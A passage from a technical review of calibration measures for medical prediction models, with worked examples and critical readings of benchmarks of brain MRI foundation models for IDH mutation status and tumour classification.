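so that of all the patients who receive 30%, 30% have the condition. This is a weak demand in one respect. A model that gives every patient the local prevalence satisfies it perfectly and cannot tell any two patients apart. It is also a statement about one population, and nothing in it carries over to another hospital.

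Machine-learning papers often use a different definition, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the class it considers most likely, and predictions with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, this can hide a serious error. If a model overstates everyone's risk by ten percentage points, patients with a predicted risk of 35% have a true risk of 25%, so the answer "no" has a confidence of 65% but is right 75% of the time. Patients with a predicted risk of 65% have a true risk of 55%, so the answer "yes" also has a confidence of 65% but is right 55% of the time. With equal numbers of both, the average accuracy is 65% and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

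### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups patients into bins by predicted probability and plots, for each bin, the share who have the condition against the average predicted probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The diagram shows which probabilities are too high or too low, but its shape depends on the tester's choice of bins. A point from five patients also looks the same as one from 500 unless the tester adds confidence intervals.

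Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\right|$$

Here n is the number of patients, n_m is the number in bin m, and the other two symbols are the bin's observed frequency and average probability. Suppose 60 patients receive a predicted probability of 10% and nine of them (15%) have the condition, while 40 patients receive 60% and 20 of them (50%) have it. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

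Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of patients. The choice matters a lot when a condition is rare. If nearly every patient receives a predicted risk below 10%, ten equal-width bins put nearly all of them in the lowest bin. A model that predicts 2% for patients with a real risk of 8%, and 8% for those with a real risk of 2%, can then still have a measured calibration error close to zero. Equal-count bins would separate these patients, but might put a patient with a predicted risk of 15% in the same top bin as one with 80%.

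*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared equal-width and equal-count bins on simulated predictions whose true calibration error was known, and found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derived upper bounds on the bias of both schemes and used them to find the number of bins that minimizes the bias.

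Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. It also does not measure how well the model separates patients with a condition from those without it, so a useless model that gives every patient the local prevalence as their risk has an ECE of zero in a large enough sample.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared gap between each patient's probability and the outcome, (p − y)², and needs no bins. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three terms when patients in a group share the same probability:

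$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}(\bar p_m-\bar y_m)^2-\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}(\bar y_m-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the separation between groups (usually called resolution), plus the uncertainty that comes from prevalence alone. For the 100 patients above, this is 0.0055 − 0.0294 + 0.2059 = 0.182. The calibration error is only 3% of that score, so the Brier score can easily change for reasons other than calibration.

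The uncertainty term also makes raw scores from different sites hard to compare. A model that gives every patient the prevalence as their predicted probability scores 0.22 at a hospital where a third of patients are positive, but 0.03 at one where 3.1% are. A Brier score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent at the first hospital but worse than predicting the prevalence at the second. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the score from predicting the prevalence, so it is 0 for a model that does no better than the prevalence and 1 for a perfect model.

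Log loss averages −ln(p) over patients who have the condition and −ln(1 − p) over those who do not. It differs from the Brier score mainly for confident mistakes. For a patient who has a mutation, lowering the predicted probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the log loss from 4.6 to 6.9, but the squared error only from 0.980 to 0.998. A few such patients can therefore dominate the log loss of a small test set, and a single probability of exactly zero for a patient who has the condition makes it infinite.

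Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities give the best expected score. This is the main reason to report one of them alongside ECE, which a model can improve by becoming less informative. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses both ECE and Brier score for a similar reason, since Brier score also reflects a model's performance.

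### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians usually fit a small logistic regression to the model's outputs:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The tester then fits α again with β fixed at 1 to get the calibration intercept. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk on average.

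The 100 patients above have an intercept of about −0.07, which looks fine because the average probability (30%) almost equals the observed frequency (29%). But their slope of 0.67 shows that the probabilities are too extreme. A model can also have a good slope and a poor intercept. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for ovarian cancer called ADNEX, which had an AUROC of 0.91 and a slope of 0.93 on 894 new patients. Its intercept was 0.81, which means that the real odds of cancer were on average more than twice those the model gave.

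In a 2018 conference abstract printed in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, R. J. Stevens and K. K. Poppe argued that the calibration slope alone does not necessarily measure calibration, although 30 of the 40 papers they examined interpreted it that way. Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 together do not guarantee that the calibration curve follows the diagonal, because a straight line can fit a bent curve well on average.

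### Temperature scaling, and why it may not travel

Guo and colleagues found that large networks tend to be overconfident. They suggested this happens because, once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence.

Temperature scaling is their simple repair. The developer trains the network as usual and then freezes it. The network processes a set of labelled scans that it did not train on, the calibration set, and the developer keeps the logits, which are the raw outputs z before conversion to probabilities. A search then finds the single number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest log loss on these scans when every logit is divided by it:

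$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

From then on, the program divides every new logit by the same T. With a T of 2, for example, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 82% instead of 95%. The order of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. On one natural-image benchmark, the method cut a network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

That result requires the calibration scans and the test scans to come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state. The temperature measures how overconfident the network is on one site's scans. Suppose patients with a logit of 3 have an 82% risk at the first hospital, so the right temperature is 2. At a second hospital with thicker slices, the network may produce the same logits but be right less often, say for 70% of those patients. The right temperature there would be about 3.5.

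Roschewitz and colleagues measured this conflict across eight image classification tasks with real shifts, including scanner changes in mammography and population changes in chest X-rays. Adding some unrelated images to the calibration set could improve calibration on shifted data, but often worsened it on familiar data. None of the tasks used brain MRI, though the reasoning does not depend on the organ.

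Temperature scaling can also fail when the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every later prediction into a certainty. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 in this situation. They also trace the method back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to check the calibration of yes-or-no predictions. The temperature is the inverse of the calibration slope (β = 1/T), so temperature scaling can correct the spread of the probabilities but not the intercept.

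### First worked example: a change in prevalence

Hollet, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used five public collections of glioma scans in *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status*. The IDH mutation is present in 33% of tumours in the Dutch collection, EGD, but in only 3.1% of those in UPENN-GBM, from the University of Pennsylvania.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in EGD and gives a tumour a 60% probability of being mutated. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a scan equal the odds before seeing it times a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a scan is among mutated tumours than among unmutated ones. Odds are p/(1 − p), so the 60% probability corresponds to odds of 1.5 and EGD's 33% prevalence to odds of 0.49. The scan's likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5/0.49, or about 3.05. In UPENN-GBM the odds before the scan are 0.032, so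 the odds after it are 0.032 × 3.05 = 0.097, a probability of about 9%.

The table repeats the calculation for the other collections and adds the Brier score of the prevalence-only strategy.

| Collection | Patients | IDH mutated | Correct probability for the same scan | Brier score of giving everyone the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGD | 467 | 33% | 60% | 0.22 |
| UTSW-Glioma | 619 | 28% | 54% | 0.20 |
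| UCSF-PDGM | 494 | 21% | 45% | 0.17 |
| UCSD-PTGBM | 123 | 9.8% | 25% | 0.09 |
| UPENN-GBM | 515 | 3.1% | 9% | 0.03 |

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. It divides the logit by T, and a tumour with a probability of 50% has a logit of 0, so it stays at 50% for any T. The correct figure in UPENN-GBM is 6%. A pure prevalence shift multiplies every tumour's odds by the same factor, here 0.065, so it changes the calibration intercept (to −2.7) and leaves the slope at 1. A hospital can also keep the probabilities and move its decision threshold instead. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, gives a formula that converts a threshold of 50% in EGD to 94% in UPENN-GBM.

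Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, simulated such shifts in 30 medical imaging tasks by removing patients from the test sets until one class was up to ten times as common as another. Temperature scaling alone did not keep the models well calibrated. Calibration stayed good when they added an offset to the scaled logits and fitted both with each class weighted by its expected share at the new site. This method needs an estimate of the local prevalence but no labelled local scans. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a contest to detect early oesophageal cancer, still describes prevalence shift as a problem that common workflows neglect.

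Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if mutated tumours look alike in both places, and unmutated ones do too. Godau and colleagues guaranteed this by taking both groups from the same dataset. The assumption is doubtful for gliomas, because all 515 tumours in UPENN-GBM are grade 4, the most aggressive, whereas at least 156 in EGD are of lower grade. The figure of 9% is a much better guess than 60%, but the true figure could be higher or lower than 9%.

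### Second worked example: class weights

When positive cases are rare, developers often multiply the training loss for each of them by a factor a, so that the network does not learn to answer "no" every time. Consider patients whose true risk is p and who receive the probability s. Their expected loss is

$$-a\,p\ln s-(1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

and it is lowest when

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=a\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight therefore makes an ideal probe's predicted odds a times the true odds. Hollet and colleagues trained linear probes on their image encoders with a set to the number of negative cases per positive case, capped at 10. UPENN-GBM has 31 negatives per positive, so a is 10 there. For a tumour with a true risk of 3.1%, the odds rise from 0.032 to 0.32, and an ideal probe predicts a probability of 24%.

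Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove this relationship and reverse it. With the weight written as a, their correction is

$$p=\frac{s}{s+a(1-s)}$$

Networks trained to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays, using several different weights, produced outputs that closely followed the predicted curve. The formula restored calibration.

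The formula may work less well on small datasets, where training can stop far from the best possible solution. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews methods that balance the classes by creating artificial rare cases, and cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration caused by these methods.

Class weights may not even improve predictions. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, balancing the classes by duplicating, removing or synthesizing cases. The AUROC did not improve, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. Their data were mostly tables of clinical measurements, but Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found much the same for chest X-rays. Networks trained without weights and adjusted afterwards beat weighted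 ones at every stage of training, even on the weighted loss.

Weighting can also distort comparisons between models. Hollet and colleagues weighted the loss for the image encoders' probes and for a logistic regression on hand-designed tumour measurements, but not for TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables that needs no further training. Part of any calibration gap between TabPFN and the others may come from the weights, which they could have checked easily with the formula above.

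### Third worked example: too few patients

UCSD-PTGBM has 123 patients, and 12 of the tumours (9.8%) have the mutation. Hollet and colleagues calculated ECE with ten equal-count bins, which puts 12 or 13 patients in each. If the true rate in the population these patients came from is also 9.8%, a model that gives every patient that probability has a real calibration error of zero. Its tied predictions would be split between bins at random.

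Each bin of 12 patients contains 1.2 mutated tumours on average, but the actual count is always a whole number. About 29% of bins contain none, which leaves a gap of 9.8 percentage points between the predicted and observed frequencies. With two mutated tumours, the observed frequency is 16.7% and the gap is 6.9 points. The gap averages 6.7 points over all possible counts, so a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE near 0.07. With equal-width bins, the same model and patients would give an ECE of about 0.02, because every patient would fall into the same bin.

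For a model that gives everyone the prevalence π, the expected ECE with M equal-count bins and n patients is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{M\,\pi(1-\pi)}{n}}$$

Ten times as many patients would reduce it to 0.02. Getting it down to 0.01 would take about 5,600.

Roelofs and colleagues observed the same effect in simulations with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, where a perfectly calibrated model consistently appeared to have a large error. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models, so small samples make good and bad models look more alike. One remedy estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. Another, which they introduced, uses as many equal-count bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from bin to bin. When they used ECE to choose a recalibration method for ten networks, they found the best method three times with the standard version and seven times with their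 own.

A tester can also estimate the floor by simulation. A computer draws artificial outcomes from the model's own probabilities, calculates the ECE and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real ECE falls within the range of these values, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

### Brain age and tumour outlines

A brain-age model predicts a number, so calibration needs another definition. If the model gives only a single age, calibration naturally means that people with a predicted age of 70, for example, are 70 on average. If it also gives a spread σ, testers can check how often its intervals contain the true age. If the errors are normally distributed, about 90% of people's true ages should fall within 1.64σ of their predicted ages, and intervals at other levels should also contain their stated share. Intervals from conformal prediction, which guarantees a coverage rate under stated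 conditions, can be checked the same way.

Coverage averaged over everyone can hide poor coverage in some groups. BrainDINO's average error in predicting age, for example, was more than four times as large for people over 70 as for young children. If its errors are bell-shaped and centred on zero, an interval of ten years either side of the predicted age would contain the true age of nearly every young child but only about 55% of people over 70. The tester should therefore report coverage by age group and the average interval width, since a model can reach any coverage by widening its intervals.

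Some FOMO25 teams applied a linear correction to remove age bias from their predictions. This bias arises because a model that minimises squared error pulls its predictions towards the average age, so it underestimates the age of old people and overestimates that of young people. The uncorrected predictions are still calibrated at the home site, where people with a predicted age of 70 are 70 on average. Stretching the predictions to remove the bias breaks this calibration. TUKE's correction may well have helped in Denmark, but a lower age error is not evidence of better calibration.

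A segmentation network gives every voxel a probability of lying inside the tumour. If it is calibrated, 70% of the voxels it gives a probability of 70% lie inside the doctor's outline. Background voxels can hide calibration errors at the tumour's edge, because a BraTS volume has 240 × 240 × 155 voxels, or about 8.9 million, and most are obviously not tumour. Suppose a network's probabilities are off by 30 percentage points on 20,000 voxels along the edge and right everywhere else. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.0007 over the whole volume but 0.06 over the 100,000 voxels nearest the tumour, so a reported ECE means little unless the tester specifies the region.

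Errors in voxels from the same scan tend to be correlated. A hundred patients supply hundreds of millions of voxels, but the uncertainty of the result depends mostly on the number of patients, so a bootstrap should resample patients rather than voxels. A tester can also compare the expected tumour volume, which is the sum of the voxel probabilities, with the outlined volume at each site. A network that has learned to outline the whole tumour will fail this check at sites where radiologists outline only the core.

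### What to report for each site

Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of probabilities among patients with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit is the share of all patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. At a decision threshold t, the weight is t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 10% counts nine unnecessary interventions as equal to one missed case. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but its net benefit at that threshold was 0.44, only slightly above the 0.43 for operating on every woman.

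A test across several hospitals should also report the calibration intercept and slope, and the raw and scaled Brier scores, because they separate problems that ECE mixes together. If a report includes ECE, it should give the type and number of bins, whether ECE was calculated from the probability of the condition or the confidence in the answer, and the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model at that sample size. Each hospital should have its own row of results, with the numbers of patients and positive cases, because overestimated risks at one hospital can cancel out underestimated risks at another when the data are pooled.

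Many test sets are too small for the full list of measures. Van Calster and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the condition and 200 without, and accepted the calibration intercept and slope alone for smaller sets. Reaching 200 patients with the condition takes about 2,000 patients at a prevalence of 9.8%, and about 6,500 at 3.1%. UPENN-GBM falls well short of that threshold, with 16 mutated tumours.

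Testers should also publish the results twice, once with the model's original probabilities and once after correcting for class weights and local prevalence. The original probabilities are what a hospital would get on the first day. If a large error disappears after the correction, the hospital can fix it with an estimate of its own prevalence. An error that remains probably comes from the scans, the patients or the labels, and fixing it will require labelled local cases. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The higher prevalence should have made the model underestimate risk, but the model overestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Correcting for prevalence alone would have raised its probabilities further and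 made the error worse.

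## How well calibrated are the models on familiar and unfamiliar data?

FOMO25 did not score calibration, so the evidence comes from smaller studies. The most informative for brain MRI is the IDH benchmark by Hollet and colleagues, because it tested the same classifiers on patients from the training collection, patients from other collections, and a group of patients who had already been treated.

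### The IDH benchmark

Four collections of 467 to 619 patients each supplied both training and test patients: UCSF-PDGM, UPENN-GBM, EGD and UTSW-Glioma. The fifth, UCSD-PTGBM from San Diego, served only as an external test. Most of its 123 patients had already had surgery, so many of the scans show a cavity where the tumour used to be.

Every classifier used a FLAIR scan and a contrast-enhanced T1 scan. Four were linear probes on the frozen encoders BrainIAC, MRI-CORE, BiomedCLIP and BrainDINO. The other two used radiomics, here 107 hand-designed measurements per image of the tumour's shape, brightness and texture. One fed these measurements to a logistic regression and the other to TabPFN, which takes the labelled training patients and a new patient together as input and produces a probability without fitting.

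Differences in input made the comparison between classifiers uneven. The radiomics measurements came from inside the tumour outline, and the three slice-based encoders received slices selected using that outline. BrainIAC received the whole brain and condensed it into one embedding, so its results may reflect this set-up as well as its pretraining.

Hollet and colleagues split each collection five times into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also applied each trained classifier, unchanged, to all patients in every other collection. They scored the classifiers' probabilities without temperature scaling or any other correction.

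### Two measures, two winners

On patients from the same collection as the training data, TabPFN ranked best, with an average AUROC of 0.92. Logistic regression reached 0.88, BiomedCLIP 0.85 and BrainDINO 0.82, and the other two encoders usually ranked last. When the models were tested on a different collection among the main four, the AUROC of the stronger classifiers typically fell by 0.05 to 0.15, and TabPFN still ranked best.

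Every classifier's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.30 lower on the San Diego data than on its home data. BiomedCLIP overtook TabPFN, which came second on average. BiomedCLIP reached 0.740 when trained on UCSF-PDGM. The highest AUROC, 0.743, came from a BrainDINO probe trained on UPENN-GBM, which has only 16 mutated tumours. Surgery is one reason for the drop, and tumour grade is probably another. All the San Diego tumours are grade 4, while three of the training collections also contain lower-grade tumours, which often carry the mutation and tend to look different.

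The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in each setting. The last column is a calculation explained below, not a result from the benchmark.

| Test patients | BrainIAC | MRI-CORE | BiomedCLIP | BrainDINO | Logistic regression | TabPFN | Weighted probe with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF-PDGM, home | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| UPENN-GBM, home | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
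| EGD, home | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| UTSW-Glioma, home | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Transfer between these four | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| UCSD-PTGBM, external | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

TabPFN has the lowest ECE in every row, including San Diego, where BiomedCLIP ranked patients better. Hollet and colleagues conclude that the right model depends on the use, since triage needs accurate ranking and decisions at a risk threshold need trustworthy probabilities.

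The general point is sound, but different models led on the two measures only in San Diego. TabPFN led on both measures on familiar data and in transfers between the main collections. San Diego has only 12 mutated tumours, and a standard approximation gives an AUROC of 0.74 on such a group a standard error of about 0.085. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.91, which is too wide to establish that BiomedCLIP ranks these patients better than TabPFN. The benchmark reports a standard deviation of 0.07 for BiomedCLIP's AUROC, but this covers variation between retrained probes, not chance in which patients were tested.

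### How much of the error comes from the probe

The image encoders' probes were trained with extra weight on mutated tumours, which multiplies an ideal probe's predicted odds of mutation by that weight. The weight was about 3.8 for UCSF-PDGM, 2.0 for EGD and 2.6 for UTSW-Glioma, and it was capped at 10 for UPENN-GBM.

If a probe's embedding held no information about the mutation, training without class weights would teach it to predict the local prevalence for everyone, and its ECE would be close to the minimum that chance allows. With weights that exactly balance the classes, it would predict 50% for everyone. Its ECE would then be 0.29 in UCSF-PDGM, where 21% of tumours carry the mutation. In UPENN-GBM, where the weight is capped, it would predict 24% for everyone and have an ECE of 0.21.

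The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for every setting. BrainIAC's measured ECE is close to the calculated value in all rows but one, and both are 0.24 across the transfers. MRI-CORE's ECE is within 0.05 of the calculated value in every row. The probes on these two encoders therefore behaved much as if they gave nearly everyone a probability around 50%.

Undertraining can also produce this result. A probe begins training with outputs near zero, or probabilities near 50%, and a slow learning rate or early stopping can leave it there. Hollet and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on the order of the patients. A probe with probabilities between 49% and 51% therefore scores as well on that measure as one that uses the whole scale, if both rank patients in the same order. BrainIAC's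 exception, an ECE of 0.32 in UPENN-GBM with a standard deviation of 0.18, would fit a mixture of probes stuck near 50% (an ECE of 0.47) and probes that had learned the weighted answer.

The encoders are still partly responsible for the poor calibration, because the class weights distort probabilities most when an embedding separates patients badly. With the UCSF-PDGM weight, a tumour with a true risk of 2% gets 7%, one with 20% gets 48%, and one with 90% gets 97%. Calibration therefore suffers little when a classifier places most patients near 0% or 100%. But BrainIAC's ECE of 0.28 does not show that every classifier built on it would give a hospital probabilities this bad. An unweighted probe might be well calibrated even if it barely separated patients.

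Comparing logistic regression with TabPFN is cleaner because both used the same radiomics measurements. Their AUROCs on the home data differed by only 0.04, but on UCSF-PDGM the ECE was 0.26 for logistic regression and 0.04 for TabPFN. Only the logistic regression used class weights, and it also had a penalty on large coefficients. The researchers again chose the penalty's strength based on ranking performance, and a strong penalty pulls probabilities towards the middle.

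BiomedCLIP is evidence that weighting cannot fully explain the models' calibration. Its probe had the same loss as the other three encoders' probes, and its ECE on familiar data was 0.09 to 0.13. The stronger evidence comes from San Diego, where an ideal weighted probe with an AUROC of 0.74 should have had an ECE of about 0.28 if its scores were bell-shaped in both groups of patients. BrainDINO's ECE there was 0.26, but BiomedCLIP's was 0.13.

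It is unclear why the BiomedCLIP probe appears to have an advantage. It has 3,072 inputs and only about 330 to 430 training patients, so it can fit nearly all the training labels, and the class weights then matter much less. Such a probe tends to give extreme probabilities, and confident answers of "no mutation" are usually right in a group where 90% of patients have none. The benchmark would need a second run without class weights, or the simple correction for them, to separate this effect from a real advantage in BiomedCLIP's embeddings.

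### What 123 patients can show

TabPFN's external ECE of 0.07 has the opposite problem. It matches the chance floor of about 0.067 for a calibrated but uninformative model on these patients, so it is consistent with perfect calibration. (A model that separates patients well has a lower floor, because outcomes vary less among patients whose risk is close to 0 or 1.)

An ECE of 0.067 is also consistent with fairly bad calibration. If a model gave every San Diego patient a risk of 3%, as one trained on UPENN-GBM might, it would understate the real risk by a factor of three. Its expected ECE would still be only 0.085, and the difference from 0.067 is about as large as the normal variation between samples of this size. A program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.10, better than all four image encoders and the logistic regression.

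The same caution applies to TabPFN's best result, 0.03 on UPENN-GBM. Only 3.1% of those patients have the mutation, so a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would also score 0.03.

The transfers between the four main collections are a better test, because each used a whole collection of about 500 patients. TabPFN averaged 0.09 on them, compared with 0.14 for BiomedCLIP. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that TabPFN's probabilities are more reliable than those of the image probes as trained, though an unweighted image probe might close the gap.

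Averaged over the four collections, home ECE was about 0.11 for BiomedCLIP and 0.07 for TabPFN. Each rose by only about 0.03 on unfamiliar patients. The true increase is probably larger, since the home test sets had only 70 to 93 patients and small samples inflate ECE. Some transfers are also worse than the average. A classifier moved from EGD to UPENN-GBM should greatly overstate the risk, while one moved from UTSW-Glioma to EGD faces almost the same prevalence. The standard deviation of TabPFN's ECE in these tests, 0.07, is nearly as large as the average.

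### The best-calibrated network changes with the dataset

Excluding TabPFN, the models' calibration ranking changes from dataset to dataset. BiomedCLIP's ECE was less than half of BrainDINO's on UCSF-PDGM and half on the San Diego data, but BrainDINO was slightly better calibrated on EGD and UTSW-Glioma.

Breast imaging shows a similar pattern. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* compares five networks on two collections of tissue slides and one of ultrasound images. Four were frozen networks with a small classifier on top, and the fifth was a plain convolutional network trained from scratch. ResNet50 and DenseNet201 had the lowest ECE on the first slide collection, where DenseNet121 was noticeably worse, but DenseNet121 had the lowest ECE on the second.

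All five had a higher ECE on the ultrasound images, which were the smallest and most varied collection. Some of that increase may again be due to sample size, since few images fell into each bin. These networks are not MRI foundation models and were not tested on brain images, so the comparison supports only the weaker claim that a low ECE on one dataset is a poor guide to ECE on another.

### Temperature scaling on tumour images

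The IDH benchmark did not test recalibration. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) tested it on an easier task, classifying single MRI slices as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. The study fine-tuned six networks on a public collection of 7,216 images. Two are foundation models: DINOv2-L, trained on natural photographs by self-distillation, and MedSigLIP-448, trained on medical images paired with text.

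All the networks were underconfident on the validation images, which is unusual for large networks. The likely cause is label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. With Asare's setting and four classes, the target is 92.5% for the correct class and 2.5% for each of the others. A network that matches these targets exactly is 92.5% confident, but the networks here were right on 98% to 99% of validation images.

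The fitted temperatures were therefore below 1, between 0.58 and 0.68, which sharpens the probabilities. The size of the correction follows from the target confidence of 92.5%, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.925/0.025) = 3.6 between the correct class's logit and the others. Dividing by a temperature of 0.6 widens the gap to 6.0, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. That matches the validation accuracy but is too high for the test images, which the networks classified correctly only about 95% of the time.

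The table gives the results on 1,600 test images from the training collection and 1,675 external images from BDNeuro-MRI, a separately published dataset. Asare removed the BDNeuro-MRI images that duplicated the training collection. Both external columns use temperatures fitted on images from the training collection.

| Network | Home accuracy | Home ECE, before scaling | Home ECE, after scaling | External accuracy | External ECE, after scaling |
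|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6% | 0.040 | 0.037 | 93.0% | 0.055 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0% | 0.058 | 0.035 | 93.1% | 0.047 |
| Swin-V2-S | 94.5% | 0.053 | 0.040 | 86.0% | 0.100 |
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3% | 0.062 | 0.031 | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8% | 0.054 | 0.043 | 92.7% | 0.056 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4% | 0.041 | 0.039 | 77.6% | 0.205 |

Scaling lowered the home ECE of all six networks but raised their log loss and Brier scores. For MedSigLIP-448, the ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.039, while the log loss rose from 0.234 to 0.270. Scaling probably turned an average underconfidence of about four points into an overconfidence of about four points, which would explain why the ECE barely changed. The log loss would have risen because the sharpened network made more confident mistakes.

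Asare attributes the mismatch to the difference between the validation and test images. More than a third of the test images have near-copies in the training data, so even the results on familiar data are probably better than the networks would achieve on new patients.

### MedSigLIP on images from elsewhere

MedSigLIP-448 had the best validation accuracy of the six networks and the worst result on external data. Its accuracy fell by almost 18 percentage points to 77.6% and its ECE rose to 0.205, though its AUROC, averaged over the four classes, stayed at 0.981. The accuracy and ECE suggest an average confidence of about 98%.

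About 320 of the network's roughly 375 errors were tumour images classified as showing no tumour, a mistake it made on 22% of the tumour images. This explains how the AUROC could stay so high. A network that scores "no tumour" too high by a similar amount on every image will miss some tumours but still rank the images in the same order.

Temperature scaling cannot correct this kind of shift, and the temperature fitted on the home data probably made the calibration error worse here. Without scaling, confidence would have been roughly 92% and the external ECE about 0.15. Fitting an offset for each class on a few labelled images from the new source might remove much of the error.

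Correcting for prevalence would help less. Gliomas made up a quarter of the training images and half of the external ones, while the share of images without a tumour fell from a quarter to 13%. Adjusting for both changes multiplies the odds of glioma against no tumour by about four. That can reverse only the least confident mistakes, since 98% confidence means odds of about 50 to 1.

ViT-L/16, a vision transformer pretrained on labelled photographs, lost neither accuracy nor calibration on the external dataset. The two convolutional networks and DINOv2-L did only slightly worse there than on familiar data. Medical pretraining therefore gave no protection in this test, but one training run per network and one external dataset are not enough to rank the pretraining methods.

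Combining networks helped when the combination did not depend on the validation images. A plain average of the six networks' probabilities had an external accuracy of 95.0% and an ECE of 0.043. When Asare weighted the networks by validation performance, MedSigLIP-448 received 71% of the weight, external accuracy fell to 78.3%, and ECE rose to 0.145.

Another recent result looks surprisingly good next to these figures. Younis, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *A calibration-aware hierarchical CNN-SWIN fusion framework*, trained a network on one public dataset with the same four classes and tested it on another. The network combines a convolutional network with a transformer and is not a foundation model. They report an accuracy of 99.2% and an ECE of 0.0041 without recalibration.

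The ECE adds little information beyond the accuracy here, because a network that is right 99.2% of the time and always 100% confident would have an ECE of only 0.008. The accuracy is higher than any of Asare's networks achieved, even on familiar data. Younis and colleagues describe their two datasets as independent, but 72% of BDNeuro-MRI turned out to duplicate a public collection, even though it was published separately. A similar overlap would produce results like theirs.

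### Multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease

The other large comparison that includes calibration is *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces BrainFedFM and tests it against rival models. BrainFedFM is a convolutional network that learned to fill in hidden parts of 164,707 scans. In federated pretraining, each site trains on its own scans and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which combines them, so no scans leave the site. The study simulated its 42 sites from public and controlled-access research collections.

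For each task, the researchers fine-tuned seven networks on the same patients. The table shows five of the networks on two diagnostic tasks. The first is to distinguish people with multiple sclerosis from healthy controls in a Siberian dataset. The second is to sort scans from ADNI-4, the latest phase of the ADNI study, into normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease.

| Network | Pretraining | Multiple sclerosis, balanced accuracy | Multiple sclerosis, AUROC | Alzheimer's, balanced accuracy | Alzheimer's, AUROC |
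|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | None | 75.6% | 0.810 | 56.7% | 0.924 |
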